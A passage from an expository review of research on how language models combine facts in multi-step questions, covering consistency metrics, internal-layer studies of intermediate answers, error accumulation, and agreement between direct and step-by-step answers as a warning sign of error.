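Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a similar pattern and were more specific about which pairs of facts models can combine. They trained small models from scratch on an artificial world of symbols, so they controlled everything the models saw. Training included every individual fact but only some of the two-step combinations, all built from the same subset of the facts.

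After enough training, the model answered new combinations of facts from the first group perfectly. It also improved on combinations in which only the first fact came from outside that group. But when the second fact came from outside the group, the model stayed close to chance no matter how long it trained, even though it had learned that fact individually.

A model may therefore need practice at using a particular fact as a second step, which could explain the results with invented facts. A real fact, such as the capital of France, has probably appeared in many combinations during training, while an invented one has appeared only alone. However, the models in Zhang and colleagues' main experiment had only eight layers and learned from symbols rather than text, so this explanation may not apply to large models.

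### Two documents in different languages

Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, supplied the facts as documents and dropped every question that a model could answer without all of them. In one question, the model has to name the government position held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. An English document identifies the actress as Shirley Temple, and a French one says she served as chief of protocol. Other versions used Russian, Arabic and Chinese.

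Meng and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the whole question and each of its two sub-questions. The model had answered both sub-questions correctly in up to 18% of the cases where it got the whole question wrong. The 18% was for questions and documents that were all in Chinese. With mixed languages, the rate was at most 11%, so mixing languages didn't make this kind of failure more common.

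The 18% is a share of the wrong answers, whereas a compositionality gap is a share of the questions where the model got both sub-questions right. Suppose the model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong, including 9 where it got both sub-questions right. If it got both sub-questions right on 45 of the 100 questions, its gap is 20%, but if it did so on only 30, its gap is 30%.

The opposite result was more common: the model answered the whole question correctly but got the first sub-question wrong. In mixed-language settings, this happened for 12% of the correctly answered questions in English and 33% of those in Chinese. For example, the model might fail to name Shirley Temple but still say that the actress was chief of protocol. The compositionality gap excludes these cases because it counts only questions for which the model got every step right.

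The model still used the document about the film in such cases. Meng and colleagues measured how much removing parts of each document reduced the probability of the right answer, and the film document accounted for at least a third of the combined effect. Adding other documents on similar topics also made the model's answers much worse. So a model can use information from the first step without being able to answer a question about it.

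Meng and colleagues then tried to repair the failures by guiding the model through three prompts:

1. Ask the first sub-question.
2. Put the answer into the second sub-question and ask that.
3. Show the model both sub-questions with its answers, and ask the original question again.

This method raised the model's average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, from 7.16% to 39.77% on questions it had originally failed despite answering both sub-questions correctly. Asking the model to "think step by step" without giving it the sub-questions helped less. But the sub-questions came with the dataset, so the result doesn't show that a model could find the right steps for itself. Meng and colleagues offer the method as a diagnostic tool, not for practical use.

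A score of 39.77% is surprisingly low, because by the third prompt the model has already answered the second sub-question and should only have to repeat that answer to answer the whole question. Giving the model the reference answers to the sub-questions made little difference in these cases. Some of the apparent failures to combine steps may therefore be other errors, such as incomplete answers or answers in the wrong language. Meng and colleagues found both kinds of error when they examined the model's answers more generally.

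### Consistency in causal reasoning

Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, defined compositional consistency differently from Chen and colleagues, as giving equal answers for combinations that are equal in theory. If it costs 1.5 to go from X to Y and 2.0 to go from Y to Z, a model should give 3.5 both for the cost from X to Z and for the sum of the costs of the two shorter trips.

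They also score correctness separately from consistency. An answer is *externally valid* if it matches the truth, and a set of answers is *internally consistent* if they match one another. For example, a model might be asked whether 12 is divisible by both 2 and 3, and then whether it is divisible by 6. If the model answers yes to both questions, its answers are valid and consistent. If it answers no to both, they are consistent but invalid. If it answers no and then yes, they are inconsistent, and only the second is valid.

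Chen and colleagues' measure mixes validity and consistency, because it also depends on whether the sub-answer is right. In the newer scheme, a model that carries one mistake through all its answers counts as invalid but consistent.

Two answers can both be accepted as correct and still be inconsistent if the tester allows for small errors. For example, if the true value is 0.50 and the tester accepts anything within 0.1, estimates of 0.42 and 0.58 both pass, but they are 0.16 apart, so they don't match each other.

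Maasch and colleagues applied the scheme to cause and effect. They used a quantity called the probability of necessity and sufficiency, which is the probability that an effect would happen with its cause and wouldn't happen without it. Suppose X affects Y only through C. As long as causes only ever make their effects more likely, the values multiply:

$$\mathrm{PNS}_{XY} = \mathrm{PNS}_{XC} \times \mathrm{PNS}_{CY}.$$

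If the value is 0.8 from X to C and 0.5 from C to Y, it must be 0.4 from X to Y. A model's answers are inconsistent if they imply 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6.

The model reads about a made-up situation and answers yes-or-no questions about what would happen if the cause were present and if it were absent. The tester calculates each value from the difference between the two rates of "yes" and then does the multiplication, so the model never has to state these probabilities. For each value, Maasch and colleagues sampled 1,000 sets of background conditions and asked about each five times. They needed that many because random variation in a small sample could make the two sides of the equation differ even if the model made no mistakes.

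Because the situations are fictional, a model can't have memorised the answers. The test measures whether the model's answers about X and Y fit with its answers about the links between them. It doesn't show whether the model can combine two values itself, because the tester does the multiplication.

The experiment tested seven models from the Llama, Phi and GPT families, with and without a chain of thought. On one fairly simple word problem, their results ranged from invalid and inconsistent to valid and consistent. Errors increased with the complexity of the causal path for every model except o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

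Some of the errors had little to do with combining steps. On their project page, Maasch and colleagues report that some models misread the causal relations in the text, handled numbers badly, or stopped reasoning too early, while others understood the relations but used faulty logic. The researchers call the problem that o1 solved a toy task and recommend testing newer reasoning models on more complex causal networks.

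## What happens inside the model between the steps

A model that can name a book's author and give that author's birth year has both facts in its weights. If it still gets the year wrong when asked when the book's author was born, something fails between the two steps. The wrong year doesn't show what failed, so researchers have examined the activations inside models, mostly small open ones, as they answer.

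### Reading a layer as if it were the last

Current language models are stacks of layers. The model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to the numbers in that list before passing it on. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 32 layers, and the 70-billion-parameter version has 80. After the last layer, a final step converts the list into a probability for every possible next token.

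The logit lens applies that final step early. If $h^\ell$ is the list of numbers after layer $\ell$, the lens computes

$$p^\ell = \text{Softmax}(\text{Unembed}(h^\ell)),$$

where Unembed gives every token a score and Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is what the model would answer if the remaining layers did nothing. Hugging Face's *J-Space* introduces the method with a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. If a model answers this in two steps, "spider" should rank high in some middle layer before "8" takes over.

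The lens can mislead, though. In *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024) used it on true-or-false logic problems and found that the second-to-last layer of Llama 2 7B gave "True" a probability of over 90% whatever the problem was. They also warn that the model may not use the information a researcher can extract from a layer. For example, "spider" could show up in a middle layer and have no effect on the "8".

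### Two routes to the same answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick used the lens on Llama 3 (3B), looking only at questions whose steps the model could answer. At each layer, they checked how high the intermediate answer ranked among all possible tokens.

When the task was to find a word's opposite and translate it into Spanish, the English opposite appeared clearly in the middle layers, before the Spanish word. The lens showed no trace of the director at any layer when the model had to go from a film to its director's birth year, even when the model got the year right. In 82% of examples, the trace of an intermediate answer was either strong or almost absent.

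Across tasks, the strength of the trace only weakly predicted accuracy, explaining 22% of the variation ($r^2 = 0.22$). Only twelve tasks had enough correct answers to include, so a relation this weak could be due to chance, and the true one could also be a good deal stronger. In four other models, trace strength explained between 8% and 45% of the variation. Intermediate answers also showed up in many of the questions that the model got wrong.

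The geometry of the model's vocabulary better predicted whether the model answered directly or worked in steps. A model represents each token as a point in a high-dimensional space, once as input and once as output. For some tasks, a single linear map takes each question's input point to roughly the output point of its answer. The better a linear map fitted a task, the weaker the trace of an intermediate answer ($r^2 = 0.65$). Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that models learn to answer such tasks directly, and work in steps when no such map is available.

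This is a correlation, and it weakened to $r^2 = 0.30$ with a different method of decoding the layers. The fit may also be overstated for some tasks. Birth years probably lie close together in the model's space, so an arrow that always landed among them would score well even if it missed the right year.

Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether the intermediate answers had any effect by copying the model's internal state from one question to another. They took the state while the model was finding the German for one word's opposite, and inserted it while the model was finding the Spanish for another word's opposite. The original Spanish answer became much less likely, and the Spanish for the first word's opposite became somewhat more likely. The copied state therefore carried an opposite that the model could use, but it also carried something more, because the German for that opposite rose in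 likelihood by about as much.

The prompt may also affect how the model reaches its answer. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) gave Gemma 2 27B puzzles that provided a place and required the capital of its country, without naming the country. The model appeared to infer the country first, and it relied on this step more when the prompt contained more solved examples.

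### When the first step finishes too late

A model runs through its layers once for each new token, always in the same order. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues argue in *Hopping Too Late* (2024) that this explains many failures on two-step questions. Their example is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the intermediate answer is John Lennon and the final one is Yoko Ono. If the model doesn't identify Lennon until layer 12, but the fact about his wife is stored in layer 8, it has already passed the layer it needs.

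Experiments on six open models used a method called Patchscopes. It takes the model's internal state at the word "Imagine", inserts it into a second prompt that asks for a short description of something, and lets the model write. If the model describes John Lennon, the state contained information about him. The method recovered this intermediate answer in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered the full question correctly. The intermediate answer usually appeared in early layers at the word "Imagine", and the final answer appeared in later layers at the end of the prompt.

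If the model fails because the intermediate answer appears too late, that answer should first appear in a later layer on questions the model gets wrong than on questions it gets right. The table gives the average layer where it first appeared.

| Model | Number of layers | Question answered correctly | Question answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
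| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 |

Llama 3 8B fits the explanation well, but in two of the six models the intermediate answer came slightly *earlier* in the failures.

Biran and colleagues found more direct evidence with an experiment they call back-patching. They copied the internal state from a later layer into an earlier one and let the model continue from there, which gave it a second pass through some of its layers. This produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions that a model had failed even though it could answer each step separately.

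In those figures, a question counts as rescued if *any* choice of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 ways to move a state from a later layer to an earlier one, and with that many attempts some will succeed by luck. It would help to know how often an unrelated change, tried in as many places, also gives the right answer. Biran and colleagues don't propose back-patching as a practical method, and expect that a chain of thought would work far better. Their account suggests this is because once the model has written "John Lennon", the name enters again at the first layer.

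Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in their small model trained on artificial facts, where they could examine the cause more closely. The model had formed the intermediate answer by the fifth of its eight layers, but it couldn't use that answer to look up a second fact that had appeared in training only on its own.

They trace this to how the model learns single facts. When it learns that John Lennon's wife is Yoko Ono, the lower layers retrieve "Yoko Ono" and the upper layers only have to pass it on, so the upper layers never learn to retrieve the fact. A linear formula could predict the final state from the state at layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-step questions, where the upper layers have to do more than pass an answer on.

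Zhang and colleagues then trained only the upper layers on the single facts, presented as internal states instead of words. The model got much better at the combinations it had failed before, although this training included no two-step questions. Making the top four layers identical to the bottom four, so that the model ran through the same layers twice, also helped. Both results support the idea that the fact is in the wrong place when the model needs it, at least in a model this small.

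On longer questions, a model's layers don't strictly follow the order of the steps. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes studies in which early layers identify the intermediate answer and later layers use it. But Liu, Liu and colleagues point out in *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) that most such studies used only two-step questions. They tested GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four steps, and saw the expected order on two-step questions. On four-step questions that Llama answered correctly, the final answer was first readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate answer at layer 5.6.

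Liu and colleagues conclude that early layers recall many loosely related facts at once, and later layers select from them. This fits an earlier finding by Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024) that middle layers represent a set of possible intermediate answers. On this view, an early final answer is a bit like a hunch. Disturbing the early layers affected GPT-J more at the end of the prompt than at the subject of the question. The reverse was true of Llama, the stronger model, so GPT-J probably relied more on hunches.

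### Replacing Texas with California

The most detailed study of a commercial model is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The study investigated whether the model represents Texas internally before giving that answer.

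Single neurons in a language model tend to serve several unrelated functions, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for parts of the model, made of 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognizable concept. They then drew an attribution graph, which shows which features strengthen which others on a given prompt. In this graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

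The graph describes the stand-in, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it named something that wasn't a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, it answered "Sacramento".

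Changing the intermediate answer changed the final one as two-step reasoning predicts, which is much stronger evidence than a word appearing in a middle layer. But the graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin. The swap shows that the route through Texas can determine the answer when the intermediate step is altered, but not how much each route contributed to the original "Austin".

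The example was also selected. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

Anthropic has since described a set of internal patterns in Claude that it calls the J-space. Once "France" is active there, the model can recall the country's capital, its currency or its continent. A model that works in steps needs intermediate answers like this, which it can use for any second step. Anthropic says simple factual recall doesn't involve the J-space, so a model could answer each step without the J-space but still need it to combine the steps.

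### Do errors multiply with every step?

Dziri, Lu and colleagues argued in *Faith and Fate* (2023) that errors build up so quickly with each step that models of this type may be unable to do long tasks reliably. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and accuracy fell towards zero as the problems grew.

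In the simplest case, a model gets each step wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, and never recovers. The probability that $n$ steps are all correct is then $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With an error rate of 2%, this probability is 82% for ten steps and 13% for a hundred.

Dziri and colleagues also allow for recovery. Let $s_n$ be the chance of being right after *n* steps, and let *c* be the highest chance that a step brings a model that has gone wrong back to the right value. Then

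$$s_n \le (1-\varepsilon-c)\,s_{n-1} + c,$$

and as *n* grows, the limit on accuracy approaches $c/(c+\varepsilon)$. They assume that *c* is much smaller than $\varepsilon$, because a model that continues from a wrong number will reach the right one only by luck. If $\varepsilon$ is 2% and *c* is 0.2%, accuracy on very long tasks can't exceed about 9%. If *c* is 18%, the limit is 90%.

The argument therefore depends on whether models can notice and correct their mistakes. The models of 2023 mostly wrote out their steps without going back to check them. A reasoning model can go back and check a step, so its recovery from an error doesn't depend only on luck, and the formula no longer implies that the model must fail.

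Later results don't follow the simple formula closely. The reasoning model o1 did not show the rise in errors that Maasch and colleagues saw in the other models they tested. In tests by Detkov and colleagues, Kimi's scores on the longest chains fell much faster than a constant error rate would predict. Running out of layers could cause such a sudden drop, but Detkov and colleagues didn't look inside the models.

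### Right answers from wrong steps

Dziri and colleagues also checked the written steps behind correct answers. On four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size left out of training, 82.3% of the correct final answers had at least one mistake in the working. They suspect the models had memorized some of the products. A model can also get parts of an answer from simple patterns, since the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers.

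A consistency test can't detect whether a model skipped an intermediate step. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and goes straight from Dallas to Austin without using Texas. Its direct answer still agrees with the one it gives when the question is split into steps, and both are correct.

Shortcuts like this seem to occur in real models. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still answered some multi-step questions after researchers removed the models' knowledge of the first step. This may not matter to someone who only wants the capital, unless the facts change. A model that learns that a company has moved to another country may still name the old country's capital when asked for the capital of the country where the company is based.

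A researcher can find out which route a model took by changing the intermediate answer inside it and checking whether the final answer changes to match. This requires access to the model's internal states, which developers of closed models don't normally give to outside testers.

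## Disagreement between direct and step-by-step answers as a sign of error

A user can compare a model's direct and decomposed answers with only a few prompts, without an answer key or access to the model's internals, and could treat a disagreement as a warning not to trust the direct answer. The warning's usefulness depends on how often the direct answer is the wrong one when the two disagree, and on how often the model makes the same mistake both ways, which produces no disagreement.

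### Questions with blanks

*Operads for compositional reasoning in LLMs* (Bottman and Richardson, 2026) puts this comparison in mathematical form. An operad is a collection of operations, each with any number of inputs and one output, plus a rule for plugging the output of one operation into an input of another. In the paper's "questions operad", the operations are question templates. "Who was President at ...?" has one blank, for a time, and its answer is a person. "When did World War 2 end?" has no blanks. Plugging it into the first template gives "Who was President when World War 2 ended?"

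A template can have more than one blank. To find out how long the Titanic took to sink, you could ask when it hit the iceberg and when it sank completely, then put both answers into "How long was it between ... and ...?" Bottman and Richardson call such an arrangement a tree of questions. An operad requires that the order of plugging make no difference, so joining the last two questions of a chain before adding the first must give the same whole question as starting from the other end. (In English the wording may vary, so they require only the same meaning.)

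A model's *answers* may still depend on which questions the tester joins. "Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended?" splits into three questions, about the date, the President and his wife, and the tester can ask them in four ways:

- Ask all three separately.
- Ask who was President when World War 2 ended, then who that man's wife was.
- Ask when World War 2 ended, then who was First Lady at that time.
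- Ask the whole question at once.

Llama 3 8B correctly answered "Bess Truman" in each of the first three cases, but answered "Eleanor Roosevelt" when asked the whole question at once.

Bottman and Richardson call these versions partial collapses. A tree of *n* questions has *n* − 1 connections, and the tester can join or separate the questions at each one, so there are $2^{n-1}$ versions. A model is operadically consistent on the tree if it gives the same final answer for every version. A tree of ten questions has 512 versions, but a two-step question has only two, which give the direct and decomposed answers.

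Unlike Chen and colleagues' measure, operadic consistency ignores whether the sub-answers are right. A model that gets a sub-answer wrong is still consistent if its final answers agree, and inconsistent if they differ. In the earlier invented example of 100 expressions, the model's rate on Chen and colleagues' measure rose when it stopped carrying its mistakes through, but its operadic consistency would fall from 50% to 40%.

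Disagreement can be a useful warning even in the cases that Chen and colleagues leave out. *Operadic consistency*, by Bottman, Liu and Richardson, includes a question about how many people can play the game based on the show that "Steven the Sword Fighter" is part of. When asked for the show, Llama 3.3 70B answered "Sixteenth episode". Its step-by-step answer was "No multiplayer" and its direct answer was "Four characters", but the right answer is seven. The disagreement reveals a real failure, even though the model went wrong at the first step.

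### Agreement and accuracy across twelve models

Bottman, Liu and Richardson tested twelve models, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on two-step questions from four datasets, with 403 to 625 questions from each. Human annotators had already split the questions into steps. MuSiQue and DROP questions came with a passage containing the relevant facts, while HotpotQA and StrategyQA questions required the models to rely on memory. Most DROP answers are numbers, and StrategyQA answers are always yes or no.

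Each question took three calls with greedy decoding, one for the direct answer and two for the decomposed one. The models had to give short answers without explanations. The researchers scored how well the direct and decomposed answers matched, and separately scored whether the direct answer was correct.

They compared operadic consistency with several other signs of confidence:

- Majority-vote agreement is how often the final answers match when the model writes several chains of thought for the same question.
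- Semantic entropy measures how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings. If a share $p_i$ of the answers has meaning *i*, the entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is 0 when all ten samples agree and 0.69 when they split evenly between two meanings.
- Self-rated confidence, or P(True), is the probability that the model gives to "yes" when asked whether its own answer is correct.

The table gives the correlation across models between each signal and accuracy. The researchers reversed the sign of semantic entropy so that higher values mean more confidence.

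| Signal | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | StrategyQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operadic consistency | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Majority-vote agreement (10 samples) | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among 10 direct answers | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy (10 samples) | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Self-rated confidence (nine models) | 0.02 | −0.42 | −0.04 | 0.21 |

Only operadic consistency did well on all four sets. Majority-vote agreement matched it on HotpotQA and DROP, but its correlation fell to about 0.45 on the other two. With only twelve models, a correlation of 0.45 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.8, so these data are too limited to show how weak the relation is.

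The results also depend on how the researchers compare answers. An earlier abstract of Bottman and Richardson's theory paper reported no correlation between accuracy and agreement among repeated samples in tests of eight models. In the later study, one such correlation on StrategyQA rose from −0.28 to 0.70 when the researchers extracted the "yes" or "no" from each answer instead of counting shared words, a method that had penalized wordy models.

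Operadic consistency is also sensitive to how answers are matched. On DROP, its correlation with accuracy falls from 0.86 to 0.37 under the dataset's standard scoring, which treats "five" and "5" as different answers. The researchers are right to treat them as the same. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged all the matches instead, the correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.97, so the relation doesn't depend on one scoring rule, though its exact strength varies with the rule used.

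Bottman, Liu and Richardson also predicted models' accuracy from their agreement rates. They fitted a straight line to eleven models and used it to estimate the accuracy of the twelfth. The estimates were off by 3.0 percentage points on average and 13.1 at worst. When they used majority-vote agreement from ten samples instead, the average error was 4.6 points. On MuSiQue and StrategyQA, the line fitted to all twelve models explains 88% of the variation in accuracy, so its typical error is about a third of the error from guessing the average accuracy for every model.

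The researchers call this a label-free estimate because it doesn't check the new model's answers against an answer key. But fitting the line requires the accuracy of eleven other models on the same questions, and anyone with the answer key needed to measure that could grade the new model directly. The method would be much more useful if a line fitted on one set of questions worked on another, which the study doesn't test.

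### Choosing which answers to trust

A user usually wants to know whether a particular answer is right, not how accurate the model is on average. In selective prediction, the model answers a question only when some measure of confidence is high enough, and otherwise passes it to a person or a better system.

Suppose a signal ranks five answers from most to least trustworthy, and they turn out to be right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Accuracy is 100% when keeping only the top one or two answers, and 67%, 75% and 60% when keeping the top three, four and five. These five accuracies average 80%, while a random ranking would average 60%. Another measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. Here it is five out of six, or 83%, while a random ranking would score 50%.

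For each model in turn, the researchers used the other eleven to fit a formula that predicts whether an answer is right. One version used majority-vote agreement among three samples, and the other added operadic consistency. Adding it raised the average accuracy by 8.6 to 9.6 points, depending on the question set, and the ranking measure by 9.2 to 16.4 points.

The paper describes the comparison as using equal compute because each signal takes three calls to the model, but the combined formula needs both signals and therefore six calls. A fairer comparison would also give the majority vote six samples. The extra calls probably don't explain the whole gain, since adding operadic consistency to ten samples also helped on every question set, though by less.

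The best signal for judging individual answers varied by dataset. Pseudo-R² measures how well a signal predicts which answers are right, from 0 (no help) to 1 (perfect prediction). Operadic consistency scored highest on HotpotQA (0.179) and MuSiQue (0.199), but on DROP it scored 0.089, against 0.152 for semantic entropy. It still added information on all four datasets. With majority-vote agreement and semantic entropy held constant, the odds of a right answer were about 9 times as high on MuSiQue, and about 3 times as high on DROP, when the direct and decomposed answers fully agreed as when they did not agree at all.

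The comparison with majority voting also favors operadic consistency because the researchers graded the model's direct answer, given without any reasoning. Operadic consistency compares that answer with a second one, whereas majority-vote agreement is measured only across chains of thought. A model may reach the same right answer in all ten chains and still get the question wrong when it has to answer at once, and majority-vote agreement would not reveal that error.

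### How much of the correlation is built in

The link between agreement and accuracy doesn't by itself show that agreement measures skill at combining steps. Suppose a model's direct answers are right 60% of the time and its decomposed answers are right 80% of the time, independently, and that it gives the same wrong answer both ways on 5% of all questions.

| Direct answer | Decomposed answer | Final answers | Share of questions |
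|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | agree | 48% |
| right | wrong | differ | 12% |
| wrong | right | differ | 32% |
| wrong | the same wrong answer | agree | 5% |
| wrong | another wrong answer | differ | 3% |

The two answers agree on 53 of every 100 questions, and the direct answer is right on 48 of those 53 (91%). When they differ, it is right on 12 of 47 (26%). Disagreement would therefore be a very useful warning of error, but the example doesn't show how the model combines steps. Any second source, such as a person using an encyclopedia, would give the same figures if it were right 80% of the time and made the same number of matching mistakes.

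The same reasoning applies to correlations across models. If direct answers are right with probability *a* and decomposed answers with probability *d*, and if a share *q* of the double failures gives the same wrong answer, then

$$\text{agreement rate} = ad + q(1-a)(1-d).$$

In the example, *d* is 0.8 and *q* is 5/8, so the agreement rate is 0.675*a* + 0.125. Models that differ only in their direct accuracy would therefore lie on a straight line, with a correlation of 1. At least part of the correlation of about 0.9 in the real data therefore follows from how the measure is built.

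Researchers relied on this relation long before they applied it to language models. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, started from the intuition that classifiers are more likely to be right when they agree, and estimated their accuracy to within a few percentage points without any labels. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives a formula that relates the two rates. When only two answers are possible,

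$$\text{accuracy} - \text{agreement rate} = e - 2b,$$

where *e* is how often the second source is wrong and *b* is how often both are wrong. If the questions in the example were all yes-or-no, *e* would be 20% and *b* 8%, so the agreement rate would be 56%, four points below the accuracy. The two rates are equal if the first source also gets exactly half of the second source's mistakes wrong.

A model's direct and step-by-step answers don't necessarily go wrong on different questions, though. If Llama 3 8B answers "Eleanor Roosevelt" every time it gets the whole First Lady question, repeating the question will never reveal the error, but splitting it will. In the table of correlations, agreement among repeated direct answers did much worse than operadic consistency on every set. This is decent evidence that splitting a question provides something close to an independent check.

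Bottman, Liu and Richardson go further and describe operadic consistency as a check on whether the model's reasoning is coherent. They ruled out one simpler explanation, that it only detects questions on which the decomposed answer is unstable. When they sampled the second step ten times, agreement among those samples was no substitute for operadic consistency. Another possible explanation is that any reasonably accurate second method would work as well when compared with the direct answer. The obvious test is to compare the direct answer with a single chain-of-thought answer, which none of their baselines does.

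The example also suggests that when the two answers differ, switching to the decomposed one is better than refusing to answer, because it is right in 32 of those 47 cases (68%). Always using the decomposed answer would raise accuracy from 60% to 80%. The selective-prediction results measure the accuracy of direct answers only, so they don't show how much operadic consistency would help a user who already uses whichever kind of answer is more accurate overall.

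### Mistakes that both answers share

Agreement is reassuring only if the model rarely makes the same mistake both ways. Suppose the direct and step-by-step accuracies are still 60% and 80%, but both answers are wrong on 15% of the questions, and are always identical when both are wrong. The two answers then agree on 70% of the questions, and the shared answer is right in only 79% of those cases, down from 91%. Disagreement becomes a slightly stronger sign that the direct answer is wrong, because that answer is right in only 17% of the cases where the two differ.

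Nobody seems to have measured how often direct and decomposed answers share a mistake in large current models, but there is evidence on how often repeated samples do. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer with greedy decoding and in all fifteen samples. On science questions, these repeated errors were about as common in large Qwen and Llama models as in small ones, or slightly more so. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size, so repeated errors made up a larger share of the mistakes in larger models.

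Semantic entropy ranked right answers above varied errors 82–92% of the time, but above repeated errors only 36–54% of the time, which is about chance. The drop follows almost by definition, since the entropy is zero when every sample agrees. Self-rated confidence doesn't depend on samples, but it also fell, from 67–85% on varied errors to 53–75% on repeated ones.

Splitting the question into steps could catch some of these errors, such as a persistent "Eleanor Roosevelt", but not a mistake in a fact that the model uses in both its direct and step-by-step answers, such as a wrong birth year for John Boyne.

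*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) pools results from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who drew 50 samples per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of the results. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement results. Across all the models and tasks, the rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59.

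Some of that agreement came from the multiple-choice format. When Ding shuffled the answer options on 48 of the questions, GPT-4.1 mini kept choosing the same content on only 35% of them. On 50 GPQA questions, agreement correlated with correctness at 0.31, the model's stated confidence at 0.21 and P(True) at 0.19, but the margins of error were too wide to rank the three signals. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and isn't a reasoning model, but a small follow-up with ten samples per question found that Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong on 36% of the questions where its samples mostly agreed.

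A different model's answer isn't always independent either. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Ding found much more overlap on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those 14 (71%), compared with the 38% predicted from their general preferences among the options. The 9.6% and 71% aren't directly comparable, because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, and each question had just three wrong options. The answer key may also be wrong for a few of the questions.

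### Who writes the steps

Sometimes a disagreement comes from how the question was split into steps. One MuSiQue question asks what mythology the sculptor Eutychides's birth city is part of. Asked directly, Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered "Greek mythology". The annotators had split the question into "What city was Eutychides born?" and "What is ... a part of?" Given these steps, the model correctly named Sicyon, then said that Sicyon is part of Corinthia, which is also true. The second step doesn't mention mythology, so the two final answers don't contradict each other, but the case still counts as inconsistent.

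A user's new question doesn't come with annotated steps, so Bottman, Liu and Richardson also took steps from the models' own reasoning. They tested five reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.1, Cogito v2.1, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax-M2.7) on about 100 questions each from MuSiQue, StrategyQA, DROP and GSM8K. Another model extracted the first sub-question, its answer and the remaining question from each chain of thought. The researchers dropped chains with no clear split, typically 5% to 15% of the total. They then asked the reasoning model the remaining question in a new call and compared the reply with its original answer.

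For example, when asked who the female star of *Gone with the Wind* is married to, Cogito answered "Clark Gable", her co-star. It had identified the star as Vivien Leigh in its chain of thought. When asked about Leigh's marriage in a separate prompt, it named both of her husbands, including Laurence Olivier, the expected answer.

For these models, agreement among three samples predicted correctness better than operadic consistency did, with a pseudo-R² of 0.174 against 0.128. The two signals together reached 0.226, so each contained some information that the other lacked. Adding operadic consistency to three samples raised average accuracy in selective prediction by 1.7 to 4.2 points, much less than for the other twelve models. With ten samples, the gains on StrategyQA and DROP were small enough to be due to chance.

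One likely reason for the weaker result is that the model writes out its reasoning before giving the original answer, so that answer isn't direct in the usual sense. The sub-answer also comes from that reasoning. If the model got the first step wrong, the new prompt contains the same mistake, and the final answers may agree because of it. In this form, the test mostly detects errors after the first step.

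Both experiments used only two-step questions. Longer questions would allow more comparisons, but Detkov and colleagues found that the open models they tested almost never answered questions with four or more steps correctly from memory without reasoning. A user would therefore have little need for a signal that such answers are unreliable.

The twelve models also didn't include the largest commercial systems, such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus, partly because some of these write long answers that are hard to score by counting shared words. A disagreement could mean something quite different for a stronger model. If its direct answers are right 95% of the time and its decomposed answers 90% of the time, and if their errors are independent and never match, the two answers will differ on 14.5% of questions. The direct answer will be right in 66% of those cases, so most disagreements will be false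 alarms.

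## Training models to agree with themselves

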